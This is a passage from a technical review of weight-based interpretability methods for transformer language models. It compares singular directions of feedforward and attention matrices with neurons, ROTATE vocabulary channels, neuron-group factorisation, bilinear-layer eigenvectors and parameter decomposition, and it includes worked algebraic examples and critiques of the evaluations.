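Some of the rejected directions were clearly polysemantic. Millidge and Black note that this counts against the simplest form of their hypothesis, in which each singular direction represents one concept.

### Labelling with GPT-3

Labelling every attention head and layer by hand would have taken hundreds of hours for the larger models, so Millidge and Black used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They presented the task as a verbal aptitude test. The prompt contained some worked examples and a list of top tokens, and GPT-3 had to name what the words had in common or reply that they had no shared meaning. Millidge and Black then used a second prompt to have GPT-3 check the answer, and they counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps.

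This time they covered both feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They took the first 30 directions of each matrix, or 4,320 across the three models' 72 layers. In each model, the share judged interpretable rose from roughly 40–50 per cent in the early layers to 80–90 per cent in the late ones. Larger models reached about the same share as smaller ones, but over more layers.

W_in and W_out scored similarly overall. The main exception was GPT-2 medium, where the score for W_out peaked in the middle layers and then fell, while the score for W_in kept rising. This matches the labellers' impression of W_out in this model. The other models had a milder fall in their last layers, which Millidge and Black could not explain.

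These are the only counts in the post that apply to value matrices, so GPT-3's reliability as a judge matters. Millidge and Black found that when the prompt contained too many examples with a theme, GPT-3 gave themes to meaningless lists, and when it contained too few, GPT-3 rejected every list. If one of the examples was about fire, GPT-3 tended to find fire in other lists. They used a prompt with mostly meaningless lists to offset the bias towards finding meaning, but thought some of the bias remained.

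The percentages depend a good deal on the wording of the prompt. Their rise with layer depth is more reliable, because GPT-3 used the same prompt for every layer and the hand labels show the same rise.

The human labellers usually rejected the first singular direction, but GPT-3 rated about 70 to 80 per cent of directions as interpretable at every position from the first to the thirtieth. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency.

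Their prompt may explain part of it. Its first worked example is a list of very common tokens, including *the*, *and*, *a* and several punctuation marks. The answer supplied is that most of the words are prepositions, but only five of the 15 are. The example shows GPT-3 that a list of frequent tokens has a shared meaning, and the first direction tends to produce such lists. It also sets a much lower standard than the 70 to 80 per cent that the human labellers required.

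An example in the checking prompt errs the other way. Its list contains *balloon*, *feather*, *flying*, *Wings* and *Winged*, but the answer marked as correct is that the words share no meaning. So the examples don't all push the score up, but they don't give GPT-3 a consistent standard. Millidge and Black had no set of correct labels to test GPT-3 against, and sometimes preferred its judgement to their own.

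Millidge and Black report no results from running the same prompts on lists from random matrices or neurons. The first comparison would have shown how often GPT-3 labels noise with a theme, and the second would have directly tested their central claim that singular directions are more readable than neurons. Their evidence for that claim consists of high scores for directions and an informal impression of neurons.

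### Searching for a concept and deleting it

If singular directions have recognisable meanings, researchers should be able to search for one by topic. Millidge and Black used the model's own embeddings to turn a set of words into a vector, then looked for the singular directions with the highest cosine similarity to it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A query of words about fire returned the fire direction they already knew about. It also returned directions for ice and rain, with strongly negative similarities.

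The search worked less well than these examples suggest. When Millidge and Black used a direction's own top tokens as the query, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. They blamed the step of converting between tokens and vectors, and hoped to improve it. Part of the gap may also arise because a few top tokens leave out much of what a direction contains. In their searches, they accepted matches with a similarity as low as 0.15.

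Deleting a direction is a more direct test of its meaning. The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of separate terms, one for each singular value, so removing direction j means subtracting a single term:

W′ = W − σ_j p_j q_jᵀ.

Deleting a singular direction needs no training and leaves the remaining terms unchanged. Millidge and Black deleted the fire direction from the OV matrix of head 3 in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word *fire*. The probability of *fire* fell substantially, much more than when they deleted the head's other directions. Deleting a direction they had labelled "ice" made *fire* more likely.

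So the token lists predicted which word the edit would affect and, in the case of ice, that the effect might be reversed. However, this result comes from a single prompt and a single head. Removing a direction from one head or layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other layers seem to do similar work. Millidge and Black thought a useful edit would have to remove directions in several places at once.

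The experiment also covers attention, where singular directions have an advantage they lack in feedforward layers. An attention head has no activation function between the information it gathers and the vector it writes, so each term in the singular value decomposition of its OV matrix is a complete step in the computation. In each step, the head measures how far its input points along one direction of the residual stream and writes a proportional amount along another. Both directions can be read as tokens.

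In a feedforward layer, p_j is a list of neuron coefficients, not a direction in the residual stream, so only q_j can be read as tokens. A good result for an attention head has to be tested separately on value vectors.

### Detector–effector units

Researchers have since applied the decomposition to other models and for other purposes, though often to attention heads. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses it to study the attention heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) looks for singular directions that have a specific function in GPT-2's attention heads.

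Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak make the current version of the case for singular directions in feedforward layers in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper as a spotlight, a category covering the top 2.2 per cent of its 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026).

Millidge and Black presented singular directions mainly as an alternative to neurons, whereas Xue and Andrzejak present them as an alternative to sparse autoencoders and other networks trained to explain a model. Training such a network takes a lot of computation, and the result only approximates the original. Singular value decomposition reproduces the weights exactly and needs no training data. On a matrix the size of GPT-2 small's, it takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most.

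Xue and Andrzejak call each term of the decomposition a detector–effector unit. One singular vector, the detector, responds to a pattern in the matrix's input. Its response scales the other, the effector, which carries the meaning of the output. For the value matrix, the detector is p_j and the effector is q_j. The layer's output, again leaving out biases, is then

FF(x) = Σ_j σ_j (m·p_j) q_j,

where m is the list of all the neurons' coefficients on the text in question. This is the same sum as before, with the neurons' contributions regrouped by direction.

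The regrouping lets us divide the layer's direct effect on a token's score among the units. Unit j contributes σ_j (m·p_j)(e_w·q_j) to the score of token w. Suppose one unit has a singular value of 10, a detector response of 0.2 and a static score of 0.3 for the token *tea*, so it adds 0.6 to the score. A second unit has a singular value of 3, a detector response of −2 and a static score of −0.5, so it adds 3. The weaker direction has five times the effect on this text, and it promotes *tea* despite the token's negative score on its list. A reader who looked only at the strongest directions, or only at the top of each list, would miss this contribution.

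Millidge and Black's token lists come from the weights alone, so they cannot show which directions matter for a particular prediction. Xue and Andrzejak add Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures each unit's direct causal contribution to the model's prediction. They call the whole framework Native Network Anatomy (NaNA). They report that, in experiments on the GPT-2 family, NaNA identifies the main pathways behind predictions orders of magnitude faster than methods that need training.

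Other researchers describe the result more clearly. According to Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, NaNA ranks the components by their contribution to a chosen token, and a small set of the highest-ranked ones is enough to recover the model's prediction of that token. This is evidence that a prediction can be concentrated in a few singular directions, although choosing components by their effect on the token makes it easier for a few of them to recover it. The result doesn't show that the directions are readable, because ranking components by contribution doesn't require reading their token lists.

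Yan and colleagues object that an explanation with few components is not necessarily simple. Nearly all the entries of a singular vector are nonzero, so in GPT-2 small each component of a value matrix connects nearly all of a layer's 3,072 neurons to nearly all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. They propose approximating a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each component has few connections. As a control, they ran exact decompositions without the zeros, and concluded that exact factorisation alone does not explain their method's advantage.

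Their objection is stronger for detectors, on the neuron side, than for effectors, on the output side. An effector uses all 768 axes of the residual stream, but this isn't a flaw because those axes are arbitrary. Its token list is as easy to read as it would be if the effector used only a few axes. But when a detector depends on thousands of neurons, it is hard to describe what the layer is responding to.

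In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) question whether decomposing the whole matrix is the right approach. In Gemma-2-2B, a newer model with gated layers, they split each layer's neurons into blocks, usually of 512, and decomposed each block's value vectors separately. They then ran the model on Wikipedia text and measured the share of the layer's squared output length that lay along each direction. The table shows the average share per direction, minus the share for random directions. The last column uses the value vectors of single neurons, chosen for their length.

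| Layer | Block-by-block directions | Whole-matrix directions | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single decomposition of the whole matrix summarises the layer's output poorly. But averaging over directions puts orthogonal directions at a disadvantage. Their default settings give 36 directions per layer. If those are orthogonal, their shares of the output cannot add up to more than 1, so the average cannot exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so each may get credit for the same part of the output. The blocks are also arbitrary, because reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the layer does.

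On that reading, the whole-matrix column is rather good. An average of 0.016 over 36 orthogonal directions means that these 36, out of 2,304 possible directions, together carry more than half of the squared length of the layer's output. But much of this could be a constant that the layer adds on every text, which would explain little about particular predictions.

The whole-matrix directions also beat single neurons in four of the five layers shown. This is a rare direct comparison of the two in a running model, but the choice of neurons favors the directions. A neuron with a long value vector may seldom fire, and Manvi and Tajreen did not select the neurons that contributed most on the text they used.

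## The case for directions found by other means

A layer's weights determine both its neurons and its singular directions, so a researcher who reads either set has few choices to make. Some researchers think neither set is the right one, because many neurons mix several concepts, and singular directions must be orthogonal even though the directions that represent concepts need not be.

A small example shows why orthogonality is a problem. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose value vectors have length one and promote *Monday* and *Friday* respectively. The vectors are 60 degrees apart because the words have a lot in common. The layer's singular directions point along the sum and the difference of the two vectors, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71. The sum promotes both days, while the difference promotes *Monday* and suppresses *Friday*. Both directions have readable token lists,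 but neither represents a single day.

In this example the neurons are the better choice. If each neuron also promoted words about chess, neither set would separate the concepts, and a researcher would need another rule for choosing directions. One such rule uses the shape of the vocabulary projection.

### Vocabulary kurtosis

A direction that promotes one clear concept should give a few tokens extreme scores and leave the rest near the average. Avrahamy and colleagues measure this with kurtosis, a standard statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If z_w is the score of token w, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, then

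Kurt(z) = average over all tokens of ((z_w − μ) / s)⁴ − 3.

The fourth power gives extreme scores much more weight than the others. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution, or bell curve, zero.

In a vocabulary of 100 tokens, one direction might give half the tokens a score of 1 and the other half a score of −1. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their average fourth power is 1, and subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of −2. Another direction might give *coffee* a score of 7.07, *bridge* a score of −7.07 and every other token 0. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but the average fourth power is 50, so the excess kurtosis is 47.

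The formula does not depend on what tokens mean, so the second result would be the same if the two tokens were *the* and a semicolon. Kurtosis also favours narrow concepts. With ten extreme tokens instead of two, and the same standard deviation, it drops from 47 to 7.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether kurtosis tracks meaning using "concept vectors", which are value vectors that Hong and colleagues had linked to particular concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They compared these with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than about 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama and 95 per cent in OLMo. In a newer OLMo model, the median kurtosis of the value vectors started near zero and rose sharply early in training, especially in the middle and final layers, so training produces the heavy tails.

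The comparison is less independent than it seems, because the concept vectors stand out partly for their clear token lists. It also shows only that neurons with a concept tend to have high kurtosis. A method that searches for high kurtosis relies on the converse, that directions with high kurtosis tend to have a concept, and there is a known exception. Some tokens hardly ever occur in training and end up with extremely long embeddings. Directions that pick out these "glitch tokens" have very high kurtosis but no concept. The searches often ended at such directions until the researchers excluded the known glitch tokens.

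### How ROTATE splits a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, takes one weight vector w of a neuron and looks for vectors that have high kurtosis but still resemble w. They call these vectors the neuron's vocabulary channels. The search uses only w and the unembedding matrix, so it needs no text.

Each round starts with a random vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to h:

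v = R w, where R = I − 2hhᵀ / ‖h‖².

This is a Householder reflection, which changes the direction of w but not its length. The algorithm then adjusts h in small steps, up to 3,000 of them, to reduce the loss

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(E v)) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises channels that point away from w. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Repeated runs from different starting points would mostly find the same channel. After each round, the algorithm therefore ignores tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so later rounds have to find directions with other extreme tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues run 50 rounds for each weight vector. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 78 per cent of the vector's length with this masking and 19 per cent without it.

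A single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length. R therefore doesn't limit which directions the search can reach, and only the cosine term ties a channel to its neuron. This also explains why adding a second reflection, which makes R a true rotation, changed almost nothing.

Together, the 50 channels reproduce the original vector w with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the loss makes a high similarity likely whether or not they are its parts. Fifty vectors that each had a similarity of 0.5 to w, and were otherwise unrelated, would add up to a vector with a similarity of 0.97. The results seem stable, though. Four runs on the same 50 neurons, each from different random starting points, gave channels that matched with an average similarity of 0.9.

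One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B shows what the method can add. Because the model is gated, the neuron can fire positively or negatively, so both ends of its token list matter. One channel of its value vector has *negative* and *positive* at the top. Other channels have their extreme tokens at the bottom, including *wasn't*, *didn't* and *until*. The neuron fires positively on text such as code with comparison operators, promoting words about polarity, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", promoting words about delay.

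Many channels are much narrower than this, as one would expect from a search for high kurtosis. Some published examples are forms of a single word, such as *platform*, *Platform*, *platforms* or *school*, *School*. Others cover a wider concept, such as *loyalty*, *loyal*, *faithful*, *allegiance*.

### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the tests concern gate vectors, which help determine when a neuron fires, rather than value vectors.

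The first measure, faithfulness, tests whether a channel's description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model describes each channel from its top 50 tokens and some texts that match it strongly. It then writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passes if the neuron responds significantly more to the fitting sentences.

Completeness measures how much of the neuron's activity the channels cover. The researchers took texts that strongly activate the neuron and assigned each to the channel it matched best. A language model then had to pick that channel's description out of five, four of which came from other neurons. Guessing would score 0.20.

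For comparison, they took the 15 SAE features most similar to the gate vector and described them in two ways. The table shows the better of the two SAE scores.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE | Faithfulness, chance | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
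| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Across both kinds of description, the SAE features scored 0.33 to 0.49 on faithfulness and 0.36 to 0.49 on completeness. ROTATE scored higher in every layer, but the SAEs were trained to explain the residual stream, not to split up a neuron's weights. About half of ROTATE's channels in Gemma also fail the faithfulness test.

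The researchers chose these layers because they expected the vocabulary projection to work well there. When they tried five others, completeness was between 0.36 and 0.44.

ROTATE's channels also helped describe whole neurons. For 150 Llama neurons, another language model compared descriptions built from the channels with descriptions from two existing methods. ROTATE won most often on texts that activated the neuron moderately. On the texts that activated it most, ROTATE was nearly tied with a method that combines example texts with the neuron's own token list.

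The main test of value vectors used Patchscopes, a technique for turning an internal vector into words. The researchers gave the model a prompt that showed several items being copied, and replaced the final item's vector with a scaled-up value vector. The model's output gave a rough reading of that value vector. When the researchers removed a channel from the value vector, that channel's top tokens appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often in the output. Removing a different channel made those tokens 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, with wide variation.

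Some drop was inevitable, because removing a channel lowers the direct scores of that channel's own top tokens the most. The contrast with other channels is more informative because it shows that the edits are specific. For the Gemma neuron described above, words like *wasn't* and *didn't* fell from about 18 per cent of the output to 2 per cent, so the value vector must have carried those words in some form. However, the test does not show how the neuron affects ordinary text, where its vector is far shorter and the model has a real context.

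Avrahamy and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to split a gate vector, on small samples from the two Gemma layers. One takes the top 50 tokens of the vector's own projection as the first channel, the next 50 as the second, and so on. It scored 0.10 on faithfulness and 0.04 on completeness. The other is FastICA, an older algorithm that separates mixed signals by finding components with high kurtosis. They applied it to the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to the gate vector, and it scored 0.25 on faithfulness and 0.18 on completeness. Neither method did meaningfully better than chance.

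The result for the first method suggests that reading further down a neuron's token list is not enough to separate its concepts. But the method's completeness score of 0.04 is strangely low, since descriptions with no information should score about 0.20. The judge consistently chose the wrong answers, so something about the descriptions must have misled it, and the method may be a weaker baseline than it needed to be.

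None of the experiments in the main paper or its appendices tests singular directions, so ROTATE's results cannot show that its channels are better than singular directions. A basic comparison would be easy because computing the kurtosis of E q_j for every singular direction in a layer requires no training. However, it would favour ROTATE, which searches for high kurtosis, while singular value decomposition never uses the unembedding matrix. For the same reason, a readable token list is better evidence for a singular direction than for a ROTATE channel.

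### Factorising neuron coefficients

Another approach looks for neurons that fire together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, run a model on text and record every neuron's coefficient at every token. This gives a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

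A ≈ Z Y.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with a weight for each member, and Y gives the amount of each group present at each token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so the method builds each token's coefficients only by adding groups. Neuron coefficients can be negative, so the entries of Z can be too. The algorithm keeps each group small by setting all but its largest weights to zero.

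The weighted sum of the value vectors of a group's neurons is a direction in the residual stream, and it can be read as tokens like any other direction. Groups can share neurons and need not be orthogonal, so *Monday* and *Friday* can each have their own direction even if the two overlap.

Shafran and colleagues studied this case in GPT-2 Large. Activating the neurons shared by all the weekday groups raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Activating the neurons found only in Thursday's group raised *Thursday* by 4.5 and lowered most of the other days. The model therefore seems to have a general weekday component and separate components that distinguish the days. This is quite close to the sum and difference that singular value decomposition gives in the two-day example. A direction that covers several related concepts is therefore not necessarily an artefact.

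They also steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by adding each direction while the model generated text, then had another language model judge whether the intended concept appeared. The neuron groups did better than SAE features in every layer tested. In the later layers, the concept descriptions came from the tokens at both ends of each vocabulary projection, so the token lists had some predictive value.

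The researchers left out principal component analysis (PCA) because earlier studies had found that it steers models less well than SAEs. PCA applies singular value decomposition to activations, not weights, so those findings are at most indirect evidence against the singular directions of W_out. The method has also been tested only on a small scale. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer, and Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still scarce.

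### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

Researchers can also change the model to make its weights easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated layers without the nonlinear function. A neuron's coefficient is then the product of two dot products, (x·g_i)(x·k_i). These bilinear layers perform almost as well as the usual gated ones.

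Suppose we want to know what makes such a layer write along a direction u. Adding up all the neurons gives

u·FF(x) = xᵀ Q x, where Q = Σ_i (u·v_i) g_i k_iᵀ.

The vector x appears on both sides of Q, so we can average Q with its transpose without changing the result. The averaged matrix is symmetric and therefore has orthogonal eigenvectors r_j, with real eigenvalues λ_j. In these terms, the layer's output along u is

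Σ_j λ_j (r_j·x)².

Each eigenvector is an input direction that the layer responds to, and the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether an input matching that direction increases or decreases the output along u. The eigenvectors for one u are orthogonal to each other but need not be orthogonal to those for another u, so the layer's input directions don't all have to belong to one orthogonal set.

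Pearce and colleagues tested this on three bilinear language models, taking u from SAE features. For most features, the top two eigenvectors alone predicted how strongly the feature fired, with a correlation above 0.75. They counted only tokens on which the feature was active, so the correlation doesn't measure how often the prediction is wrong when the feature should be inactive.

The method explains what triggers a given output direction, but it needs to be given that direction first. In a shallow model, the direction can come from the unembedding matrix. In deeper models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which require the training that a weight-only method should avoid. When no directions are available, they suggest applying singular value decomposition to a rearranged version of the layer's weights, which they tried on a model that classifies handwritten digits. They also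 expect that when many eigenvectors matter, their orthogonality will make them harder to interpret.

Most existing models do not have bilinear layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that fine-tuning can make an ordinary gated model's layers bilinear, and that the resulting model performs as well as one trained with bilinear layers from the start. But researchers who do this are interpreting the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

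### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a matrix into terms like those of singular value decomposition, but don't require the directions to be orthogonal. They can also use more terms than the matrix has dimensions, which allows for concepts in superposition.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into terms. Bushnaq and colleagues choose a split based on which terms the model needs for each token, and they train a second network to predict these. It should then be possible to remove the other terms, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. During training, the method tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

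They applied the method to all the attention and feedforward matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 terms in use, of which 205 were needed for an average token. When the unneeded terms were reduced by random amounts, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 27 per cent of its training.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone cannot determine the right decomposition, because they do not show which terms the model uses on real text. Their method, ASPD, ties each term to a feature of the residual stream. A single network decides which features are present and switches on the matching terms. Its training has two goals, to reconstruct the residual stream from the features and to reproduce the matrix's output from the active terms. For a value matrix, the output becomes

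FF(x) ≈ Σ_c g_c (r_c·m) u_c,

where m is the list of neuron coefficients, r_c and u_c are the directions that term c reads and writes, and g_c is 1 if the term is on and 0 if it is off. The formula resembles the one for singular directions, apart from the switches and the freedom to use directions that are not orthogonal. The u_c could also be read as tokens.

Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to a value matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts that activated one term and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time with ASPD and 20 per cent with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing. That method may do worse here partly because its developers designed and tuned it for a much smaller model.

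Cao and colleagues describe singular value decomposition as "limited in interpretability" but did not include it in their experiments. Their score also depends on the texts that activate a term, not the tokens it promotes, so it does not measure whether the u_c have clearer token lists than neurons or singular directions.

### What the extra freedom costs

People who prefer neurons or singular directions can reply that these methods involve too many choices. With ROTATE, the researcher sets λ, the masking threshold, the learning rate and the number of rounds, and also excludes glitch tokens. In the ROTATE paper's trials, the average overlap between a neuron's channels ranged from 0.13 to 0.46, depending on λ and the settings chosen with it. The algorithm also runs 50 rounds for every neuron, so the number of channels doesn't measure how many concepts the neuron has.

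Parameter decomposition leaves even more choices to the researcher. Bushnaq and colleagues combine five training goals, each with its own weight, and say they are not confident that their choices are the best. In the earlier *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the method's first version impractical because it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

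Both methods still take more compute than finding singular directions, though the difference is smaller for ROTATE. Avrahamy and colleagues report that ROTATE takes about 3.8 hours for one layer of Gemma-2-2B on a high-end graphics processor, but their figure of 11 minutes per round for 5,000 neurons implies closer to 17 hours. ROTATE also produces 50 token lists for each of the layer's 9,216 value vectors, or 460,800 in total, compared with 2,304 for the layer's singular directions. ASPD used two billion tokens of training text for a single matrix.

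The most serious objection is that a flexible search may find structure that the network does not use. ROTATE is especially vulnerable to this objection because it searches directly for the property that makes a token list look meaningful. For 20 gate vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues checked where each channel's top tokens ranked in the neuron's own vocabulary projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, barely closer to the top than for tokens picked at random.

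They take this as a sign that the channels reveal concepts that the ordinary projection misses. But it could also mean that the search adds those concepts. If value vectors behave the same way, the neuron itself barely promotes many of a channel's top tokens, at least on the direct path to the output.

The faithfulness scores show that the channels' descriptions predict the neuron's activity better than chance, which suggests that the channels are at least partly real. However, the descriptions also draw on texts that match the channel. Because the loss keeps each channel close to the neuron, those texts might activate the neuron even if the channel's token list were meaningless. Random vectors at the same angle to the neuron would have been a good control, but the researchers did not test any.

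ROTATE may also miss some structure. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons adjust the model's confidence or track word positions, using directions that have little to do with particular tokens. Searching for extreme token scores will miss these functions, and so will reading token lists from neurons or singular directions.

Methods that use activations are somewhat protected against finding structure that isn't there, because their directions have to account for what the model does on real text, but this may not be enough. In the forum post announcing their 2026 method, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers report that removing terms in the most damaging combinations was important for finding out which terms the model needed. They think this casts doubt on results from methods without such a test.

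Bushnaq and colleagues' own method only partly passes this test. When an algorithm had 20 steps to search for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded terms, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. With 160 steps, it was 25. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but accept that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to a search of that length.

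## How the singular directions of a value matrix relate to its neurons

People who read singular directions hope that the decomposition will separate meanings that single neurons mix together. We can settle part of this question with algebra, without token lists, because the neurons and the singular directions come from the same matrix.

### From neurons to singular directions and back

Row i of W_out is the value vector v_i. Reading off row i of the product P Σ Qᵀ gives

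v_i = Σ_j σ_j P_ij q_j,

where P_ij is the entry for neuron i in the coefficient list p_j. The lists p_j are orthogonal and have length one, so we can also solve for the singular directions:

q_j = (1/σ_j) Σ_i P_ij v_i, with P_ij = (v_i·q_j) / σ_j.

A neuron has a large weight in a singular direction if its value vector has a large component along that direction, regardless of how often the neuron fires.

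The vocabulary projection is a matrix multiplication, so token scores combine in the same way: E q_j = (1/σ_j) Σ_i P_ij E v_i. A token's score on a singular direction is a weighted sum of its scores on all the neurons. Suppose 500 neurons promote food words, and each also promotes other words that the rest do not. In the sum, the scores for food words add up, while those for the other words stay relatively small. A singular direction could therefore be clearer than any of the neurons in it. But the sum can also merge two meanings that were separate in the neurons.

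### Principal components of the value vectors

Which of these happens depends on how the value vectors lie relative to one another. Multiplying W_out by its own transpose gives

W_outᵀ W_out = Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ = Σ_j σ_j² q_j q_jᵀ.

The q_j are therefore the eigenvectors of Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. The q_j are also the principal components of the value vectors, except that principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first. Each σ_j² equals Σ_i (v_i·q_j)², so q_1 is the direction along which the value vectors' sum of squared projections is largest.

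This equation does not contain P. If we replace W_out by R W_out, where R is any rotation of the hidden units, each new value vector is a linear combination of the old ones, but the sum Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ stays the same, and so do the q_j and σ_j. The rotated layer generally computes something different, because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. Since both layers have the same singular directions, we can't determine from those directions which combinations of value vectors a layer can activate independently.

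This is harmless in an attention head's OV matrix, which has no activation function inside it, but in a feedforward layer the decomposition ignores an important difference.

Manvi and Tajreen's block-by-block method falls between reading single neurons and reading the singular directions of the whole value matrix. With one neuron per block, each block has a single singular direction, which is the neuron's value vector scaled to length one. With all the neurons in one block, the method is the ordinary singular value decomposition. Their blocks of 512 neurons keep some information about which neurons each direction comes from.

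Any complete set of orthogonal directions reproduces the weights exactly, so exactness doesn't favour singular directions either, although *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* presents fidelity to the original weights as a strength of the method. In one of their controls, Yan and colleagues used this property to rewrite a GPT-2 value matrix in random orthogonal directions without any error. Singular directions differ from other orthogonal sets because their coefficient lists are orthogonal too.

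### What the layer actually writes

The principal components of the layer's output can be quite different from those of its value vectors. Leaving out the bias, and again without subtracting the mean, they are the eigenvectors of

Σ_i Σ_k ⟨m_i m_k⟩ v_i v_kᵀ,

where ⟨m_i m_k⟩ is the product of the coefficients of neurons i and k, averaged over many texts. The two sets of components are sure to agree if every neuron has the same average squared coefficient and the average product for any two different neurons is zero. ReLU coefficients are never negative, so for a pair of ReLU neurons the average product is zero only if the two never fire together.

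Singular directions describe the output of an imaginary layer whose neurons are all equally active and unrelated to one another. A neuron that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires constantly if their value vectors are equally long. This is a concrete form of Cao and colleagues' objection that weights alone do not show which components a model uses.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect of considering only the weights in a related setting. They approximated a GPT-2 value matrix by two sparse factors that together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original. The relative error in the matrix was 0.366 when they fitted the factors to the weights alone, and 0.415 when they fitted them to the layer's behaviour on real text. The second version did less damage to the model's predictions, even though it matched the weights less closely.

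### Three pairs of value vectors

Two neurons in two dimensions are enough to show when the decomposition helps. Suppose first that *tea* has the embedding (1, 0) and *coffee* has (0.6, 0.8), and that each neuron's value vector equals one of these embeddings. Then Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the singular values are about 1.26 and 0.63, and the singular directions are

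q_1 = (0.89, 0.45) and q_2 = (0.45, −0.89).

Both tokens score 0.89 on q_1, while on q_2 *tea* scores 0.45 and *coffee* −0.45. The singular directions combine two neurons that each had one clear meaning into "both drinks" and "tea rather than coffee", as they did with *Monday* and *Friday*. For any two value vectors of equal length, the singular directions lie along their sum and difference, unless the vectors are exactly at right angles.

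A different layer could have the value vectors (1.13, 0.57) and (0.28, −0.57), which are σ_1 q_1 and σ_2 q_2. Unlike the original, this layer has one neuron for both drinks and one for the contrast between them. The two layers have the same singular directions, so the decomposition does not distinguish them, but they can write different outputs. With ReLU, the original layer can write *tea* alone or *coffee* alone, while the new layer cannot write *coffee* alone because that would take a negative coefficient.

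The singular directions can also differ between two layers that compute the same function. In a gated layer the coefficient is proportional to the key reading x·k_i, so dividing k_i by three and multiplying v_i by three leaves the neuron's output unchanged. If we do this to the *coffee* neuron, the singular directions become about (0.64, 0.77) and (0.77, −0.64). *Coffee* scores 1.00 and *tea* 0.64 on the first, much as they do on the *coffee* neuron. On the second, *tea* scores 0.77 and *coffee* −0.05. The labels change from "both" and "one against the other" to something close to "coffee" and "tea", while the neurons' own token rankings stay the same.

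Penalizing large weights during training pushes the lengths of k_i and v_i towards each other, so their lengths in a trained model are not random, though they still depend partly on the training setup. In GPT-2, lengthening one vector and shortening the other by the same factor does not leave the neuron's output exactly unchanged, because GELU does not scale in proportion to its input.

The second pair is a favorable case for singular value decomposition, which recovers meanings that the neurons mix. Let *tea* be (1, 0) and *bridge* be (0, 1), and let the value vectors be (2, 1) and (2, −1). Each neuron affects both tokens. In the sum of v_i v_iᵀ, the mixed terms cancel, leaving 8 for the first axis and 2 for the second, so the singular directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first promotes only *tea*, and the second affects only *bridge*.

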